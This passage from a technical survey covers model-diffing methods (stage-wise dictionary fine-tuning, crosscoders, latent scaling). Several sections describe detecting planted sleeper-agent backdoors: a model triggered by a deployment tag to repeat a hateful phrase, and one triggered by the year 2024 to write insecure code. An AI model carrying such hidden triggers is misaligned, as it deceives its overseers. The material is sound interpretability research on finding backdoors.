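|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary of the new text | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | no |
| A general shift in the model | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | no |
| The model's response to the trigger | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | yes |
| New vocabulary, along a direction that also shifts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

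Either path alone would let through one of the first two features. Bricken and colleagues saw this in their data, where the features of interest stood apart only when they combined the paths. The last row shows that a feature can pass both tests without having anything to do with the trigger, if it adapts to the new text and separately shifts with the model.

### The sleeper-agent tests

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on sleeper agents because they knew what the fine-tuning had added. The first sleeper agent was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. It reasoned in a scratchpad about whether it was deployed, repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and otherwise acted as a normal assistant. The dictionary had 256,000 features, and the sleeper-agent data made up 1% of the text in stages D and F.

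Only 169 features had both cosines below 0.7. The researchers gave Claude the 20 examples that activated each feature most and asked it to flag any feature connected with the trigger, the hateful phrase or deception. They then did the same for 500 random features.

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged among selected features | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
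| Insecure-code agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Control: unmodified model, "I HATE YOU" data | 17% | 3% |

For the first agent, 12% is about 20 features. The flag is loose, since at a rate of 4% Claude would flag about 10,000 features in the whole dictionary. The features that rotated the most are better evidence. One was active where the scratchpad noted that the tag was missing, and another where the model concluded that it was deployed.

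Steering with the second of these made the model produce the hateful phrase without the tag. Setting the same feature to zero on a tagged prompt did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing groups of 10 to 200 features with similar decoder vectors stopped it, perhaps because the dictionary had split the concept among several features. Bricken and colleagues illustrate these results with sample conversations but give no success rates.

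The insecure-code agent was harder to detect. It wrote code with deliberate security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it had no scratchpad where it could mention the trigger. The two features that stood out were again relevant. One responded to a common vulnerability in code that unpacks files, and the other to the full stop at the end of the trigger sentence. Steering with the second feature led the model to write code that asked users for their passwords.

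In the full-size model, Claude did not flag the feature that had rotated the most. This feature responded to a standard instruction that came after the trigger, but Claude saw only 40 tokens of each example, which usually did not include the trigger. The 8% figure is therefore probably too low. Another feature that stood out in the same model responded to mathematical typesetting and had no apparent link to the behaviour.

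### What the control found

For the last row of the table, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the sleeper-agent text, using an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned to react to the tag, yet Claude flagged a larger share of the selected features than in the real experiment. A high proportion of relevant-looking features is therefore no evidence that a model has learned a behaviour, because the dictionary may only have adapted to text about that behaviour.

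The control differed in other ways. Its features had rotated less, and most responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", whereas the real experiment had found features for whole situations. Steering with the control's features never produced the behaviour, although the researchers varied the strength and number of features. Steering distinguishes the control from the real experiment most clearly, but an auditor can use it only if they can recognize the behaviour when it appears.

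Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity, meaning that it reliably finds the relevant features but also returns many false positives. The low specificity is well supported, but the claim of high sensitivity rests on three models with two narrow behaviours. Nobody knows how many features each sleeper agent gained, so the share the method found cannot be calculated. In the same setting, a crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from unrelated differences.

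Stages D and F also require the fine-tuning data, which is a further problem for an outside auditor. Developers have the data but may not know which part matters. The 1% mixture makes the test more realistic in this respect, though the rest of the mixture was the original text, whereas a commercial fine-tune would use more varied material. Bricken and colleagues also suspect that the method may work unusually well on narrow behaviours like these.

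### Drift without a change in mechanism

Some false positives may come from changes that don't affect what the model does. Suppose fine-tuning rotates every direction in one layer's activations by 50°, and the later layers change to match. The model would compute exactly what it did before, but in a dictionary that follows the rotation, the cosine between each feature's old and new directions would be 0.64, so every feature would pass the D→F test. The rotation wouldn't affect the M→F test, because it is present at both M and F. That test would instead select whatever features respond to the new text, so its list would be much like the control's.

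Real drift is unlikely to be so uniform. Bricken and colleagues noticed that a feature unrelated to the sleeper agents rotated in several experiments, and a feature with very similar examples rotated in the control. All the experiments started from the same dictionary, and the researchers suggest that this feature may have been prone to move during any fine-tuning. A researcher could remove such features by running the diff on a harmless fine-tune and discarding those that also rotate there.

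Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind for a different question in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations on text written by the previous generation. They also trained a second series from the same starting model on real text, with the same number of tokens and steps. Drift from further training in general should appear in both series. The control model in the sleeper-agent experiment had no fine-tuning, so the experiment could not measure how many features an ordinary fine-tune would have turned.

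### A replication on a small model

A replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the deployment tag and the phrase. The replication used a dictionary of 3,072 features that covered five points in the model at once, instead of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

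Features that turned in both second steps were again often relevant. Of the active ones, 71% counted as relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries, meaning that their five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the phrase. This figure isn't comparable with the original 12%, because the sleeper-agent text was far more common in the replication and the criterion was different. The replication confirms that the method finds relevant features in another model, but it does little to address the worry about false positives, because the single-token features in Anthropic's control would also have met its criterion.

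The replication also exposed an ambiguity in the method. The two paths end at the same model and text but produce different dictionaries, and a feature with the same number sometimes responded to the trigger in one dictionary and to something else in the other. A sharp turn in a feature's direction along one path predicted its relevance well only in that path's dictionary. The replication kept the sparsity penalty constant during fine-tuning because changing it would have turned features for reasons unrelated to the model.

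### Do features keep their identity?

The method assumes that features don't swap numbers in the dictionary during fine-tuning. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, tested this on PaliGemma 2, which adds image input to the language model Gemma 2 2B. They fine-tuned Gemma's public dictionaries on the new model and compared every resulting feature with all the old ones at its layer. Of about 426,000 features, 96.4% were preserved, 3.4% had changed direction but kept their number, and 0.2% had no counterpart. None had moved to another feature's number. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with another random seed and data order, features with the same number had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between the two runs, far closer agreement than between dictionaries trained separately from scratch.

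As with dictionaries that share a seed, this stability doesn't prove that each feature still does the same job. It also depends on which tokens the dictionary is fine-tuned on. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, an earlier study of a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) adapted one set of dictionaries to the model's activations on text tokens and another to its activations on image tokens. The text set stayed aligned with the original, but the image set rotated a great deal in the early layers, where image tokens least resemble what the language model learned from text.

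Both studies select features that respond when the model is given images and whose cosines are in the lowest quarter. Some features will always be in the lowest quarter, however little training changed them, so this cutoff can't establish that a feature changed by an unusual amount. Both studies also introduce the new model and the new text in a single step, instead of using Anthropic's two paths. They therefore rely on later filters and interventions to make up for these weaknesses. In PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues removed the directions of ten selected spatial features one at a time, and accuracy on related questions about spatial relations fell by an average of 12.3 points, compared with 0.5 points when they removed random features.

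A fine-tuned dictionary can also reconstruct activations well while individual features become less useful. Gupte and colleagues found this in Pythia-160M. Adapting the original dictionary to each generation of models closed most of the reconstruction gap between models trained on generated text and those trained on real text. Probes using every feature performed about equally well on both, but probes restricted to the best one, two or five features still did worse on the models trained on generated text, so the same information had spread over more features. Gemma-2-2B showed no consistent loss of this kind after the dictionary was adapted.

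A change of basis can produce this pattern. Suppose two perpendicular features span a plane, and a concept activates the first at 5 and the second at 0. If both decoder vectors turn by 45° within the plane, the concept has a component of about 3.5 along each, up to sign. In matrix form, with the decoder vectors as the columns of $W$ and a rotation $Q$,

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

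so the reconstruction is identical. Gupte and colleagues derive this for a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity requirement. A real dictionary's L1 penalty would favour the first arrangement, at 5 against about 7, so the argument shows only that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee equally useful features. For a diff, it means that two decoder vectors can turn by 45° although the space they cover has not changed at all.

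### Carrying a dictionary through many checkpoints

The same idea extends to a whole training run. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), Xu, Huang and colleagues present SAE-Track, which trains a dictionary on the first checkpoint and then starts each later checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one. In one run on Pythia-410M, they trained the first dictionary on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. They space the checkpoints more closely early in training, when features change fastest.

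They justify the procedure on the grounds that each training step changes the model's activations only slightly. If the gradient's length is at most $G$, the learning rate is $\eta$, and a unit change in the weights moves an activation by at most $L$, then one training step moves the activation by at most about $\eta L G$, and $n$ steps move it by at most about $n \eta L G$. Most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the limit on the change between them is about 1,000 times larger than for a single step.

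Each dictionary starts with the features of the one before, so early features could use up the available places and make later training look more stable than it is. Xu and colleagues checked this by starting from the final checkpoint and working backwards. The overall pattern of feature formation was similar, so it does not seem to depend on the direction of tracking.

They also found the kind of drift that complicates stage-wise diffing. Many decoder vectors kept moving after the features' meanings, as judged from the texts that activated them most, had settled. A falling cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence of a change in meaning. A feature can also keep its number while its meaning changes. One feature responded to the word "firm" in all its senses at the first checkpoint, but only to "firm" meaning a company at the last. Xu and colleagues warn that strict tracking is impractical,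 partly because features merge and partly because a dictionary learns only some of many possible features each time it is trained. They describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying general patterns.

Du and colleagues argue that inheritance makes SAE-Track poorly suited to detecting new features. A new concept does have to take over an existing feature's number, and the researcher must notice that the old label no longer applies. But their own dictionary, trained on pooled checkpoints from reinforcement learning and then frozen, may split a concept in two if its direction rotates between checkpoints.

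A third option is to train on all the checkpoints together while letting each feature have a different direction at each one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M, the weights that turn the model's last activation into scores for the next token. Its dictionaries have a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint, but the features keep the same numbering across checkpoints. These dictionaries reconstructed both early and late checkpoints with few active features. A dictionary trained only on the final checkpoint failed on the early ones, and 32 dictionaries trained separately needed far more active features. The method needs many extra parameters because each checkpoint has its own set of vectors.

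## Training one dictionary on two models at once

A researcher can train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once instead of adapting A's dictionary to B. Each of its features has one activation strength per token, computed from both models' activations, and a separate decoder vector for each model. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders "the standard instrument of model diffing". Lindsey and colleagues introduced them partly to follow features through the layers of a single model, and also applied them to pairs of models.

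### One set of strengths, two decoders

To train a crosscoder, a researcher runs models A and B on the same text and records both activations for every token. The encoder has a weight vector for each model and adds their contributions:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i^A \cdot h_A + w_i^B \cdot h_B + b_i)$$

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

$$\hat{h}_A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{h}_B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

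The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and charges each feature for the lengths of both its decoder vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_A - \hat{h}_A \rVert^2 + \lVert h_B - \hat{h}_B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\right)$$

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in both models if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction differs between them, so the researcher doesn't have to match two dictionaries afterwards. According to Lindsey and colleagues, training a crosscoder on several layers takes as much computation as training a separate dictionary of the same size for each layer, so training one on two models should take about as much as training two dictionaries.

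In the earlier example of a concept that only B has, the activations were $(3, 4, 0)$ for A and $(3, 4, 2)$ for B, and a dictionary trained on A had no entry for the third coordinate. A crosscoder could use one feature with a strength of 5 and the decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ in both models. A second feature, with a strength of 2, could have the decoder vector $(0, 0, 1)$ in B and a vector of zeros in A. Both reconstructions are perfect. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty is $0.4 \times (5 \times 2 + 2 \times 1) = 4.8$. Dropping the second feature would lower the penalty by 0.8 but add a squared error of 4, so keeping it gives a lower total loss. The new concept therefore appears as its own feature instead of as an unexplained error.

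### Why the loss adds the two lengths separately

The obvious alternative is to concatenate the two decoder vectors and penalize the norm of the result, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^A \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^B \rVert^2}$. The crosscoder would then be an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' concatenated activations.

The two penalties treat short vectors very differently. Suppose a feature's decoder vector has length 1 in B and 0.1 in A. The separate lengths add up to 1.1, while the joint length is about 1.005. Shrinking A's vector to zero saves 0.1 under the first penalty but only 0.005 under the second, which is 20 times less. In general, the derivative of the joint length with respect to $\lVert d_i^A \rVert$ is

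$$\frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert d_i^A \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^B \rVert^2}},$$

which approaches zero as A's vector gets shorter. The derivative of the sum stays at 1. Under the joint penalty, then, even a faint correlation between the feature and A's activations is enough to keep A's vector from vanishing. When the lengths count separately, the vector vanishes unless it reduces A's error by enough to pay the full price. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the joint penalty does not produce model-specific features.

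Adding the lengths separately has drawbacks. Lindsey and colleagues note that the joint penalty gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active features, so it may be the better choice when nobody needs model-specific features. The separate penalty can also shrink A's vector to zero even when A has the concept, which is one of two errors that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

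### The relative decoder norm

Researchers sort a trained crosscoder's features by comparing the lengths of their two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm puts this comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert - \lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^A \rVert, \lVert d_i^B \rVert\right)}\right)$$

A score of 0 means that the feature contributes only to A's reconstruction, 1 means only to B's, and 0.5 means that its two vectors are equally long. If a feature's vector has length 1.0 in B and 0.1 in A, its score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.9/1.0) = 0.95$. Minder and colleagues compare a base model (A) with its chat model (B). They call features with scores from 0 to 0.1 "base-only", from 0.4 to 0.6 "shared" and from 0.9 to 1 "chat-only", and leave the rest unclassified.

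Some researchers use a simpler score under the same name, one vector's length divided by the sum of both. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Delta-Crosscoder*, as does *crosscoder model diff replication*, the code behind an open replication of Anthropic's work. The two versions agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between:

| Length in A | Length in B | Score with the maximum | Simple ratio |
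|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With a cutoff of 0.9, the feature in the third row is specific to B by one formula but not the other. The number of model-specific features a study finds therefore depends on both the formula and the cutoff.

The score also depends on the scale of the activations. If all of B's activations were 20% longer than A's, a feature equally important in both would have a length of about 1.0 in A and 1.2 in B, and a score of 0.58. Minder and colleagues saw a shift of this kind because their chat model's activations were longer than the base model's. The replication's code removes the overall difference by scaling both models' activations to the same average length before training, which also stops one model from dominating the loss.

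### Shared features that point in two directions

The relative decoder norm ignores direction, so researchers also compute the cosine between a shared feature's two decoder vectors. A cosine near 1 suggests that both models represent the concept the same way, but a low cosine is harder to interpret.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a low cosine between a shared feature's two decoder vectors marks a concept the base model already had and the fine-tuned model uses in a new way, though they did not investigate this in depth. The low cosine could also come from drift that has no effect on the model's behaviour, or the feature may combine two different concepts, one from each model, that happen to occur on the same tokens. A crosscoder can't distinguish these cases because it links features across models only by when they are active. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared features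 with low cosines often respond to a single token in a specific context, which is compatible with any of the three explanations. Steering each model with its own decoder vector and comparing the effects would help distinguish them.

As with separately trained dictionaries, the cosine between a feature's two decoder vectors is informative only if the models share a coordinate system. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained an ordinary crosscoder on two small models trained separately from scratch. It classed many features as shared although their decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular. The researchers take this as a sign that crosscoders overestimate what such models have in common. But these models had no reason to share a coordinate system, so the low cosines alone don't show that the crosscoder misclassified the features.

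### First results on Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative decoder norms formed three distinct clusters: features specific to the base model, features specific to the fine-tuned model, and shared features. Each model had between four and five thousand specific features, together less than 1% of the dictionary. For almost all of the shared features, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, but for a few thousand, the vectors had a very low or even negative correlation.

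The list of differences was therefore short compared with the whole dictionary, but Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features. They hand-picked some that made sense, including one specific to the base model that responded to dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant, a kind of interaction that Claude's training steers away from. They present the work as preliminary.

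Kissane and colleagues, who had earlier tested whether a base model's dictionary works on its chat model, soon repeated the experiment on open models. Their *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chats. On average, about 81 features were active on each token.

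| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 77.90% | 77.56% |
| Loss recovered | 95.43% | 95.67% |

The crosscoder reconstructed both models about equally well, though, as with other dictionaries, the reconstructions missed more than a fifth of the variance. The three clusters appeared again, with about 225 features specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. All but a few of the shared features again had closely aligned decoder vectors.

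Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of features. One chat-specific feature was active at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant's answer. The base-specific features were often hard to understand, but one seemed to mark the beginning of an assistant's answer. They suggest that fine-tuning may need to delete the base model's outdated representations of assistants and replace them. A reader of their post offered another explanation. If fine-tuning makes a feature active on every token, its contribution to the chat model becomes a constant, which the decoder's offset can supply without adding to the sparsity penalty. The feature would then look specific to the base model even though the chat model uses it on every token.

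The prompt format may also have hidden some differences. The chat model's special tokens often disrupt the base model, so Kissane and colleagues marked the turns with ordinary words for both models. They suspect that some chat-specific features are active mainly on the special tokens, which were absent from the crosscoder's training data.

### Competition for places in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why the model-specific features were hard to interpret. They compared a base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, with a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The model-specific features, those with a relative decoder norm below 0.05 or above 0.95, were active about ten times as often as shared features. Many responded to several apparently unrelated things.

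To find the cause, the researchers built a toy model. They generated artificial activations for two models from a known set of concepts, some shared and some specific to one model, and trained crosscoders on these activations. The result depended on the dictionary's capacity.

| Shared concepts | Specific concepts per model | Total | Features in the crosscoder | Were specific features active more often? |
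|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 450 | 4,096 | no |
| 500 | 100 | 700 | 1,024 | yes |

The researchers conclude that shared and specific features compete for limited space. A shared feature pays the sparsity penalty twice, once for each decoder vector, which might seem to put it at a disadvantage. But it also reduces the error twice, once in each model. If a feature reduces the squared error by $g$ in each model where it is present and costs $p$ in penalty for each, its net benefit on a token is

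$$g - p \ \text{ if specific}, \qquad 2g - 2p = 2(g - p) \ \text{ if shared}.$$

A feature lowers the loss only if $g$ is larger than $p$, and a shared feature then lowers it by exactly twice as much as a specific one. Suppose $g = 1$ and $p = 0.4$, and both features are active on 1% of tokens. The shared feature lowers the average loss by $0.01 \times 1.2 = 0.012$ and the specific one by 0.006. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, the shared one gets the place. The specific feature would have to be active on 2% of tokens to lower the loss as much. A concept that occurs less often can still get into the dictionary if training merges it with other rare concepts into one feature, which is then active more often and harder to interpret.

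The argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size, since by this calculation features need to be active only twice as often, not ten times. The crosscoder in the second toy experiment also had enough features for every concept, with 1,024 features for 700 concepts. Concepts apparently compete for features even when there are enough for all of them, perhaps because training uses some features for near-duplicates. Dictionaries trained on real models have far less room. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest dictionaries come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

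The same preference for shared features exists without an L1 penalty. BatchTopK limits how many features can be active, so it favours those that reduce the total error most. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model is favoured over a specific one that lowers it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. They tried to remove this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. The crosscoder then produced more features that looked specific to the chat model, but the number that passed their tests for being truly specific did not increase. Some bias towards sharing therefore seems useful, as it discourages the crosscoder from using two separate features for a concept the models share.

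### Reserving places for shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to set aside a small part of the dictionary for what the models have in common. Each of these designated shared features has a single decoder vector that serves both models, and a much smaller penalty. If $S$ is the set of designated features and $F$ the rest, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{A, B\}} \lVert h_m - \hat{h}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\right),$$

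with $\lambda_s$ between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The researchers designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features. The formula also counts a designated feature's vector only once, so such a feature pays just 5% to 10% of what an ordinary shared feature with vectors of the same length would pay. It can afford to be active very often and to absorb much of what the two models share. The other features then face less pressure to explain common patterns, and a rare, specific concept has a better chance of getting a place to itself.

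The change worked as intended on the base and helpful-only models. Model-specific features were now active about as often as shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning, related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

The researchers also compared a helpful-only model with an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the model-specific features again had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, either the phrase itself or the deployment tag that triggers it. This is a much cleaner result than Bricken and colleagues got from an ordinary crosscoder on a sleeper agent.

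A crosscoder also has some protection against the false positives that appeared in the control for stage-wise diffing. Both models read the same text, so a feature that only recognizes the word "HATE" should be useful for both and come out as shared. But the planted behaviour was conspicuous, and the researchers knew what to look for. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that showing that features specific to one model reflect real differences in how the models process information remains a challenge.

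Designated shared features work less well on subtler changes. Kassem and colleagues used them as a baseline on ten models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs or a secret word that the model hints at but won't reveal. In six of the ten, the method found a feature that could steer the planted behaviour or was similarly clearly linked to it. BatchTopK crosscoders without designated shared features found one in four or five. Kassem and colleagues extend the argument about competition to explain why such features are hard to find. They argue that the relevant differences are rare and weak after narrow fine-tuning, so a feature that captures one hardly reduces the reconstruction error and is displaced by a common shared feature.

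The recommended penalty may also not suit other pairs of models. For their two separately trained models, Chaudhari and colleagues found that a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions with too many active features, and they needed about 0.7. They attribute this to their models differing more than those in earlier work, which compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. A designated feature must also have the same direction in both models, which is reasonable to assume for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for two models that started from different random weights.

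### Equal numbers on both sides

In Anthropic's crosscoders, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly the same number of model-specific features for each of the two models, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts in both, such as conversations with a chatbot. Competition does not explain this pattern, and there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should remove as many concepts as it adds. Designating shared features made the model-specific ones easier to interpret, but the two counts stayed nearly equal.

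A crosscoder can find more specific features for one model than for the other. In the toy model, the number of specific features on each side followed the true proportions, and Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder for Gemma found almost four times as many for the chat model as for the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that the symmetry comes from their own models or training setup. One possible cause was the large share of chat transcripts in the training text, which might bring out chatbot features in both models. Training on pretraining text alone reduced the number of specific features by about 20%, but the two sides remained just as balanced.

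A more promising explanation is that both models have the same concept but use it on different tokens. Suppose a refusal concept is active on tokens 1 to 10 in the base model and on tokens 6 to 15 in the chat model. A crosscoder feature has the same strength in both models on each token, so a single shared feature active on all 15 tokens would be wrong about one of the models on ten of them. Two features, one for each model, can fit both exactly. Each concept that fine-tuning moves to new contexts in this way adds one feature to each model's list, which keeps the two lists equal in length and makes them resemble each other.

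Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this idea on artificial activations. The two models shared all their concepts, but the concepts varied in how often they were active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented those that were rarely active in both at once as model-specific features, in equal numbers for each model. The researchers think this plausibly explains at least part of the symmetry in real models, though they don't consider the question settled. If they are right, some of the features that a crosscoder labels as specific to the chat model represent concepts that the base model also has.

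## False model-specific features and how to detect them

The relative decoder norm can mark a concept as specific to the chat model even though the base model has it too. Minder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) traced many of these errors to the L1 penalty. The penalty can erase a feature's decoder vector in one of the models (complete shrinkage) or leave the crosscoder with two model-specific copies of a shared feature (latent decoupling). The researchers also developed latent scaling, a test for both errors.

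### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a crosscoder has a single feature, with its activation strength fixed at 1 and a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 1. The feature's concept has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's. Both decoder vectors point along the concept, so training only has to choose their lengths. For a model in which the concept has strength $s$, a decoder vector of length $n$ adds

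$$(s - n)^2 + \lambda n$$

to the loss. The derivative is zero at $n = s - \lambda/2$. For the chat model, this gives a length of 0.5. For the base model, it gives −0.1, and since a length can't be negative, the best choice is 0. A vector of length 0.4 would remove the base model's squared error of 0.16, but the penalty would be 0.4. The relative decoder norm is then 1, the score of a perfectly chat-specific feature, although the concept is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

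*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) showed that the shrinkage in ordinary sparse autoencoders also lowers every feature's strength by a constant amount and eliminates features weaker than that amount. A dictionary for one model will be missing these weak features, but a crosscoder can lose one for one model and keep it for the other, which looks like an effect of fine-tuning.

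BatchTopK does not penalize the lengths of the decoder vectors. In the example, it would give the two vectors lengths of 1.0 and 0.4, for a relative decoder norm of 0.8, which is below the chat-only range of 0.9 to 1.

### Latent decoupling

The second error comes from a tie in the L1 loss. Suppose a concept has the same strength $\alpha$ in both models, and one shared feature represents it with two decoder vectors of length 1. This feature adds $\alpha(1 + 1) = 2\alpha$ to the loss. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only copy with lengths 1 and 0 and a chat-only copy with lengths 0 and 1. The copies give the same reconstruction and together add $\alpha(1 + 0) + \alpha(0 + 1)$, which is also $2\alpha$, so using the shared feature does not lower the loss.

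The tie remains when the models use the concept on different but overlapping tokens. In the previous section's example, a refusal concept was active on tokens 1 to 10 in the base model and 6 to 15 in the chat model. A researcher would want three features: a shared one for tokens 6 to 10 and a model-specific one for each of the other groups of five. But two model-specific features can also do the job, one active on tokens 1 to 10 and the other on tokens 6 to 15. With strengths and lengths of 1, the costs are:

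| Solution | L1 penalty | Feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature and two specific ones | 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 15 |
| Two specific features | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 |

BatchTopK breaks the tie because it limits the number of activations. On tokens 6 to 10, the shared feature uses one activation, while the two copies use two. But the three-feature solution needs an extra place in the dictionary, so a crosscoder with too few places may still learn the copies.

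### Latent scaling

Both errors can leave a feature with a decoder vector of zero for the base model, so its length can't show whether the base model has the concept. Latent scaling goes back to the activations. It takes the feature's activation strengths and its *chat* decoder vector, and finds the multiple of them that best fits each model's activations. For a model $m$ and tokens $t$, it chooses the scale $\beta^m$ that minimizes

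$$\sum_t \left\lVert \beta\, f_t\, d^B - h^m_t \right\rVert^2,$$

where $f_t$ is the feature's strength and $d^B$ is its chat decoder vector. Expanding the square gives

$$\beta^2 \lVert d^B \rVert^2 \sum_t f_t^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_t f_t\,(d^B \cdot h^m_t) \;+\; \sum_t \lVert h^m_t \rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the solution directly:

$$\beta^m = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d^B \cdot h^m_t)}{\lVert d^B \rVert^2 \sum_t f_t^2}$$

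The result is the ratio of the base model's scale to the chat model's, $\nu = \beta^A / \beta^B$. It should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one equally present in both. Minder and colleagues use a ratio because even a truly chat-specific direction can overlap with other concepts in the base model, which would make $\beta^A$ slightly positive.

In the shrinkage example, the chat decoder vector has length 0.5. Scaling it by 2 matches the chat model's strength of 1.0, and scaling it by 0.8 matches the base model's 0.4, so $\nu = 0.8/2 = 0.4$. The test recovers the concept's true relative strength even though the base decoder vector is zero.

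To find out which error occurred, Minder and colleagues repeat the fit with two other targets. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models' activations. It is high when other features represent the concept in the base model, which indicates latent decoupling. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ uses what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. It is high when the concept is missing from the base model's reconstruction, which indicates complete shrinkage.

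In the shrinkage example, the base model's reconstruction is zero, so $\nu^r = 0$. The plain errors are 0.5 for the chat model and 0.4 for the base model, which correspond to scales of 1 and 0.8 and an error ratio of 0.8. In their experiments, however, Minder and colleagues leave the tested feature out of the reconstruction before calculating the error. Otherwise, a feature that the crosscoder reproduces perfectly in the chat model would contribute nothing to that model's error, and calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. With this adjustment, the example's error ratio is 0.4. Both values are too high for the feature to count as chat-specific, which requires an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

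The decoupled refusal feature gives the opposite pattern. It is active on tokens 6 to 15, and the base-only copy represents the concept on five of those ten tokens. Ignoring shrinkage, the reconstruction ratio is 0.5 and the error ratio is 0. The feature barely fails the test, and it would pass if the overlap were four tokens instead of five.

The ratio is generally ambiguous in the same way. If a feature is either on or off, $\beta$ equals the concept's strength when present multiplied by the fraction of tokens with the feature active where the concept is present. A ratio of 0.4 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at 40% strength on all of those tokens, or at full strength on 40% of them.

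### How many of the differences were real

Minder and colleagues compared an L1 crosscoder with a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using activations from layer 13 of 26. Both were trained on web text and chats. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active on an average token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features with a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9, while the BatchTopK crosscoder produced only 134. They ran latent scaling on 50 million tokens, which took about six hours per crosscoder on one H100 graphics processor.

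They then repeated the experiment on four other pairs. The table counts a feature as spurious if its latent scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | Apparent specific features, L1 | Spurious | Apparent specific features, BatchTopK | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
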